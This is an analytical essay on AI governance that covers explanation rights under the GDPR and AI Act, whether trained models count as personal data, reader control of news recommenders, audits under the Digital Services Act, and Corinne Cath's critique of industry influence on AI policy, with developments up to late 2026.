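Article 86 of the AI Act also gives anyone adversely affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right applies even if the decision was not automated. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

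Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the Act's postponed high-risk rules, so the loan applicant probably cannot use it before December 2027. The GDPR right is already available.

### When a model contains personal data

A right to an explanation concerns a decision, but in *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) ask whether people also have rights over the model, even before anyone uses it to make a decision. The GDPR applies to the data that a company uses to train a model, but lawyers usually treated the finished model as the company's intellectual property. This mattered because companies were increasingly selling or renting out models instead of trading the data.

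The authors challenge the usual view by pointing to two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker who already knows something about a person uses the model to estimate other facts about them from the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model that recommends a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and genetic type. An attacker knows Anna's age, weight and actual dose, 3 mg, but not her genetic type. The attacker tries the three possible types, and the model recommends 5 mg for the first, 3 mg for the second and 1 mg for the third. Anna probably has the second type, because that recommendation matches her dose. Researchers had done something similar with a dosing model for a real anticoagulant. Under the paper's definition, an attack is model inversion only if its estimates are more accurate for people in the training data than for others.

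Membership inference shows only whether a person was in the training data, but this can be sensitive too. Models often assign higher confidence to records they were trained on. If a model trained on a clinic's HIV patients assigns 98% confidence to Bob's record, but only about 75% to the records of similar people who were never patients there, Bob was probably a patient. Some attacks of both kinds require full access to a model, while others work by querying it.

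Veale and colleagues base their legal argument on an analogy with pseudonymised data. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the list of codes elsewhere, the records are still personal data under the GDPR, because someone could combine the two. They compare a vulnerable model to the coded records and the attacker's other information to the list. They cite a 2016 ruling, *Breyer*, in which the Court of Justice held that, for data to be personal, one organisation need not hold all the information required to identify a person.

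If a model were personal data, several rights and duties would follow:

- Organisations that received a model might have to publish where it came from, which would help outsiders to trace the trade in models.
- People could ask for the erasure of their data. The company might have to retrain the model, which is expensive, and removing one person would usually change little unless many people acted together.
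- People could object to the use of the model. On one reading, a single person could veto its use altogether, which the authors consider probably disproportionate.
- Companies would have to protect models against attack and discard them when they no longer needed them. Passing on a vulnerable model without a legal basis could be a data breach.

One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the results. It works less well for people with unusual data, who may need protection most.

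The authors do not recommend their own argument as a basis for governing AI. They call it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw. A secure model can still profile people unfairly, and fixing the flaw would remove the rights without making the profiling fairer. Individuals and regulators would also find it difficult to prove that a model was vulnerable, since they might not have the other data an attacker would use.

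*Governing machine learning models*, a direct reply that soon followed *Algorithms that remember*, rejects the analogy. It argues that a model holds correlations, not records, so nobody can find or delete one person's data in it as they could in a database. In one experiment, skilled workers picked a person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy using a face that researchers had reconstructed from a facial recognition model. The reply objects that the workers identified the person and the model was only a tool. It also reads *Breyer* more narrowly, as covering only legal means of identifying someone. It favours protecting people through the GDPR's existing rules on training data and security, along with other areas of law.

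The point about legal means is serious, but the claim that models contain no personal data is too general. Veale and colleagues had already cited research in which models memorised exact strings of sensitive training data. If a model can reproduce somebody's phone number, it matters little that the number is not stored in its own table row.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a similar view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. The Board also expects developers to document why they consider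 a model anonymous. This partly answers the worry about proof, because a developer that cannot support its claim may be in breach of its duty of accountability.

A later judgment complicates the analogy with pseudonymised data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency had sent people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice held that such data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, and that much depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people. On this approach, a model might be personal data for the hospital that trained it but not for a buyer who has no means of identifying the patients. If anyone can download the model, some of those who do may have the other information needed to identify the patients.

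In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR's definition of personal data, separately from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act. A narrower definition would make it harder to use data protection law to govern models. *Algorithms that remember* had never treated that law as a good foundation for governing them.

### Giving readers a voice

Harambam, Helberger and van Hoboken take a different approach in *Democratizing algorithmic news recommenders*. A news recommender is a program that selects articles for each reader, usually on the basis of what that reader and others have read. Readers rarely know which data it uses. Instead of trying to make it more transparent, the authors want to give readers a "voice" in what it shows them. They distinguish four forms:

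- alternation, or switching between recommenders or news sources;
- awareness of what a recommender does and what it knows about the reader;
- adjustment of its settings;
- obfuscation, for example by clicking on random articles to spoil its profile of the reader.

Their own proposal is a set of recommender "personae". A reader would choose a character with a recognisable approach to the news instead of adjusting a long list of settings. Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, built a prototype with three of them. The Explorer prioritises articles popular with people whose reading habits differ from the user's. The Diplomat alternates between articles that similar and dissimilar readers have chosen, so the user can follow the other side of an argument. The Wizard puts articles in random order.

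The researchers showed the prototype to 21 Dutch news readers in four focus groups. Participants valued a clear profile of their interests and some influence over the algorithm, especially when it helped them pursue their own goals. Some were sceptical. One thought the controls would give only an "illusion of transparency and control" while the company went on collecting data, and another would not bother to change the settings. The prototype contained placeholder text instead of real news, so the study gives evidence of what people think of such controls but not of how they would use them. SIDN Fonds describes a later workshop on the same idea, with fifteen Dutch and Belgian readers, in *Recommendation avatars give news algorithms a face*.

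The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, provides a weaker form of voice. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. These rules apply to Facebook and YouTube, but generally not to a newspaper that recommends its own articles on its website, the setting Harambam and his co-authors had in mind.

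Helberger and Veale, who both contributed to the theme issue, later examined these rules with two colleagues in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, 2025). They object that Article 27 does not oblige a platform to offer any choice, and that few people read terms and conditions. Article 38 guarantees an alternative, but it need not be useful, and they expected platforms to neglect it. They want citizens to have a say in what recommenders optimize for, such as a wider range of views instead of more time spent on the platform.

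A Dutch case gives their prediction some support. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and did not save a user's choice to use it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option directly accessible and to keep it on once a user chose it. The law could stop Meta from undermining the choice, but it did not require a better alternative feed.

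The Act also makes auditing a legal duty. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including to fundamental rights and elections, and pay an independent firm to audit their compliance every year. The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and if the opinion is not fully positive, the platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations. But the Act gives little guidance on which risks are acceptable, and Naudts and colleagues complain that it largely leaves the platforms to decide. An audit firm can therefore confirm that a platform followed a careful procedure even if the platform set itself a low standard.

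Even a rigorous audit may not show engineers what to change. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* makes this criticism of audits of recommendations. For that paper, researchers trained their own recommender to study how it learned and "forgot" users' politics, which gave them access to the model but made the study somewhat less realistic. Researchers who want to study the real systems need the platforms' cooperation, and the Act requires very large platforms to give them access to certain data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

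## Who sets the agenda, and how later work took up the question

The theme issue's contributors disagree about remedies, but Cath asks who sets the agenda for AI governance, what "cultural logic" it carries, and who benefits from it. Whoever sets the agenda decides which problems and remedies a policy debate will consider. A company with that power may never need to defeat a bill, because nobody will have proposed one.

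### Cath's argument about industry

Cath writes that AI programming "does not necessarily require massive resources" and that much of its value comes from data. Google, Facebook and Amazon collect large quantities of data and can use it to build new AI services, so a handful of American companies lead most of the innovation. In a footnote, Cath acknowledges that China and other Asian countries also have major companies, but considers them less prominent in global policymaking.

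Cath thinks people often justify the AI industry's close involvement in policymaking by arguing that AI is a black box, so governments need help from the companies that build it. Cath gives the example of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, whom the British government chose to advise its Office for AI. Cath relies on Kroll to reject this justification.

Finally, Cath argues that the turn to AI strengthens the big companies' market position and makes their presence in regulatory processes look legitimate. These two effects would reinforce each other only if the companies used that presence to obtain rules that favour them. Cath implies that they do, but offers little evidence. The closest is a footnote citing a report in the *Independent* that members of the European Parliament had copied lobbyists' demands into law. The same footnote mentions corporate sponsorship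 of a privacy conference in Belgium and the founders of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that promotes good practice. Sponsoring a conference gives a company access to the debate but doesn't necessarily let it control the outcome.

Cath uses "cultural logic" partly to mean American culture. An agenda built around the needs of American companies may not suit places such as the EU, which has very different privacy rules. Cath is also concerned that policymakers who constantly talk about fairness, accountability and transparency may assume that those words cover social justice and human rights. In the loan example, a debate about whether the program treats two districts equally could leave out whether lenders should collect so much personal data. Cath also complains that voluntary ethical frameworks do not deal with the internet's business model of advertising and attention. Cath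 asks whether a company might support research on fairness because it diverts attention from that business model, but does not show that any company has done so.

One of Cath's two main examples of companies' influence over regulation is the testimony of Facebook's chief executive to the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Several senators asked him what regulation of his company should look like. Cath says that companies in such cases act as "semi-co-regulators". The questions show that senators were willing to take suggestions from the company they were investigating, but not that they adopted any, and a senator might ask such a question simply to get a commitment on the record.

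### Seats on the European expert group

The second example is the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had recently appointed to help with its AI strategy. By Cath's count, almost half of its 52 members came from industry, 17 from academia and only four (about 8%) from civil society, although some affiliations were unclear.

A count like this shows whose experience a group can draw on. If the group had split into many smaller ones, civil society's four members could not have joined every discussion. But the count does not show who wrote the text, whether the industry members agreed with each other, or what a differently composed group would have recommended. The four members' influence also depends on the group's rules, since they can easily lose a majority vote but any of them can hold up a decision that requires consensus.

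The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, wrote in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, industry representatives pressed for softer language and the final guidelines did not contain the red lines. However, he drafted the list with a machine-learning expert from the retailer Zalando, who would count as industry under Cath's method. The AI Act later banned social scoring, although it does not apply to military uses.

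Equal numbers might not be enough either. In *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), Cath studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may take part, but Cath found that the group's abrasive working culture kept people out.

There is a good case for including companies, because they know how their systems fail and which safeguards are practical. A regulator that never consulted them could easily write rules that nobody can follow. Cath calls their efforts "laudable" and says that the argument "should not be read as a dismissal of the work done by industry". The introduction asks for equitable representation, which would still include companies. It would help to separate technical questions from questions about what people should have to accept. A bank's engineers are well placed to say how often a credit model makes mistakes, but they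 have no special authority on how many mistakes a refused applicant should have to put up with. Cath does not draw this distinction, although a group that writes ethical guidelines deals with both kinds of question at once.

### AI4People as a European alternative

Cath wanted more initiatives led from outside the United States and named two European examples, AI4People and a Council of Europe expert committee on AI and human rights. Cath disclosed that each had one of the theme issue's editors as a member, and that a British public research council had funded Cath's and Floridi's editing of the issue. Cath declared no conflicts of interest.

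AI4People was a project of Atomium-EISMD, a European institute for science, media and democracy. Floridi chaired its scientific committee, and Pagallo was a member. The project published its report in November 2018, a month after Cath's introduction. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, collected 47 principles from six earlier documents and reduced them to five. Four come from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. The fifth, "explicability", means that people can understand how a system works and establish who is responsible for it.

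Three of the paper's 13 authors worked in industry, at IBM Research, the internet company Naver and Digital Europe, a trade association for technology companies. The other ten had posts at universities or public research bodies. Industry's share was smaller than on the Commission's expert group, but no author listed an affiliation with a civil society organisation. One of the six documents was the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose founders Cath had cited as an example of corporate influence. So although AI4People was European, it was not separate from the industry whose influence worried Cath. The introduction treats American and corporate dominance as closely related, but an initiative can reduce the first without doing much about the second.

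The paper's 20 recommendations are less consistently pro-industry than one might expect from the affiliations alone. They include an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, compulsory liability insurance for some of them, and an ombudsperson to ensure the auditing of allegedly unfair uses. Others would suit companies better, such as self-regulatory codes of conduct and special zones with lighter regulation for testing. Floridi and colleagues also warn that "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" could stop society from getting the full benefit of AI.

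### Marda and India's AI policy

Cath also wanted AI governance to take account of concerns from the Global South, and pointed to Marda's article on India. In 2018 the Indian government was developing its AI policy largely with growth in mind. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, noted that the commerce ministry had set up a task force to "leverage AI for economic benefits", although the task force's March 2018 report also covered some ethical issues. According to Cath, Marda shows that the concerns of government and industry dominated the debate at the expense of social and ethical questions.

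Marda mainly objects that policymakers encouraged the development of AI first and considered its limitations afterwards. Marda wants them to examine those limitations while making policy, and to let the resulting social and ethical concerns influence the policy's aims. The article proposes doing this at the data, model and application stages of machine learning.

Suppose an Indian state wants lenders to assess small borrowers from their mobile phone records. At the data stage, officials would ask who is missing from the records. If they cover 900 men and 100 women, the model has much less data about women to learn from. At the model stage, officials would ask whether the model is less accurate for some groups than its overall figure suggests. A model that is correct for 90% of these men and 60% of these women is correct for 870 of the 1,000 people, so a developer could truthfully advertise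 87% accuracy. At the application stage, they would ask what happens when a branch manager treats the score as final, or when a lender uses the model in a region where people use phones differently. Each answer might lead the state to change or drop the scheme, which is much easier before it has announced a target for new loans.

India's official *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) address these concerns more fully. Their seven principles, or "sutras", include "People First" and "Fairness & Equity" but also "Innovation over Restraint". The government also created an AI Safety Institute to do research, draft standards and test systems. But in a February 2026 summary of India's AI policy, the government's Press Information Bureau still praised a "deployment-first philosophy", which is close to what Marda had criticised.

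The committee that drafted the guidelines had members from government, academia and industry, according to BestMediaInfo's *MeitY's new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework*. That description leaves out civil society, for which Marda had wanted an equal seat. The public could comment on the draft, and a second committee reviewed the comments and revised the text (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Business was also well represented on the expert council for *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a report by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, on using AI to reach 8% annual growth. The council's members included the head of the industrial group Mahindra & Mahindra and two McKinsey partners.

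NITI Aayog also addressed social questions in another report, published in October 2025, on how AI could give India's 490 million informal workers better access to healthcare, education and training. But that report treats social welfare as a benefit AI can bring, whereas Marda wanted policymakers to consider how the technology's limits might harm people.

In October 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI now justified a law, months after the government had said that it did not need one covering all sectors (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said that industry would play a key role in regulation (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry blamed developments in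 advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that the law should hold the state to the same standard as business.

### Cath's premises in late 2026

Cath's remark about resources no longer holds for the most advanced AI, because a company that wants to build a leading general-purpose model now needs enormous computing capacity as well as data. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, though not all of it goes on AI. The remark still holds for many systems that the theme issue discusses. A bank, for example, can still train a credit model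 cheaply.

This supports Cath's conclusion that few companies lead the field, but it changes the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without first owning a search engine or a social network. They needed investors and computing power more than a long record of their users' behaviour. So a policy that only made the older companies share their data would do less to spread power than people might have expected in 2018.

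Both newcomers are among the six companies that have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The other four are Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

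The accord fits Cath's description of companies as semi-co-regulators better than the Senate hearing does, because its commitments exist only with the companies' consent. It is harder to say who benefits. Safety teams and audits cost money, and the public gains if they prevent accidents. The signatories might gain too, if the accord makes binding legislation seem less urgent or if smaller rivals later have to meet standards designed for large companies. The answer depends largely on what the auditors may examine and whether they publish their findings.

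### Research on corporate influence

Later researchers have looked more closely at how companies influence the rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a main channel of influence in the United States, the most for any channel. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten named the capture of academic research. The interviews gathered informed opinions and did not measure influence, but they suggest that Cath had chosen an important question.

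In Europe, some of the influence has moved to the technical standards for the AI Act. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the 143 members of the main committee writing these standards represented companies or consultancies. This count of seats has the same limits as Cath's. But it matters more in one respect, because the expert group could only advise, while a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

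### "Dutch Comfort" and the power of the state

Cath returned to the subject in 2021, this time to disagree with Floridi. In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki had launched AI registers, public websites that list some of the algorithms a city uses and explain their purpose. Floridi praised the registers in an editorial. He hoped they would help people see AI as an ordinary public utility, and argued that officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching.

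Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, reply that the registers leave out the systems that matter most. Of the eight entries, Helsinki's five were mainly about chatbots, while Amsterdam's three covered parking control, sorting residents' complaints and detecting illegal holiday lets. Neither register covered welfare or law enforcement. Amsterdam listed its own camera cars but not those that private companies drove around the same streets. By August 2021 the city had also removed two entries, one for software that monitored whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

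The omissions mattered because of recent Dutch history. Campaigners had won a court case against a secretive system for detecting welfare fraud, and the government fell in 2021 after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Cath and Jansen therefore reject Floridi's suggestion that the public's fears came from films like *The Terminator*. They call praise for such limited transparency "ethics theater", comparing it to security checks that make people feel safe without protecting them. They also think the debate skips the earlier question of whether a city should use AI for a particular service at all.

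Cath and Jansen cite the 2018 introduction only in passing, for the general point that AI holds promise but can also do harm, but their 2021 article applies the introduction's questions to a new case. In 2018 Cath worried mainly about companies and welcomed European initiatives as a counterweight. In the 2021 article, the powerful party is a European public authority, which decides what to list and benefits when residents come to see its systems as normal.

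Cath and Jansen's criticism of the registers is stronger than their claim that AI is "rarely the right means to deliver public services". The welfare cases show that automated systems can do serious harm when officials use them to accuse people, but they are weak evidence about software that sends a complaint about a broken street lamp to the right department. The gaps in a voluntary register are a reason to distrust it, but also a reason to make registration compulsory. Cath and Jansen accept that registers can be part of a wider system with clear limits on use, and they hope the experiment will succeed.

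Later evidence partly supports both sides. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that public organisations disclose information selectively and that watchdogs and oversight authorities do not currently find the registers useful, which supports Cath and Jansen. But Nieuwenhuizen also found signs that having to fill in a register might discipline the organisations themselves. This is roughly the effect Floridi expected, although it would come more from the paperwork than from public scrutiny.

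### The research agenda

Academics set agendas too. In his survey *Governance of artificial intelligence*, Taeihagh (2021) still considered the subject "a significantly underdeveloped area". *AI spring and its regulation discourse*, a statistical study of the literature on AI regulation, found a sharp rise in publications after 2022 and linked it to regulatory initiatives, especially the AI Act. European legislators therefore seem to have strongly influenced what scholars of AI regulation study. The research is also concentrated in Europe, with few contributions from outside Europe and North America. In this literature, Cath's hope for more European leadership has come true, but the hope for more voices from the Global South largely has not.
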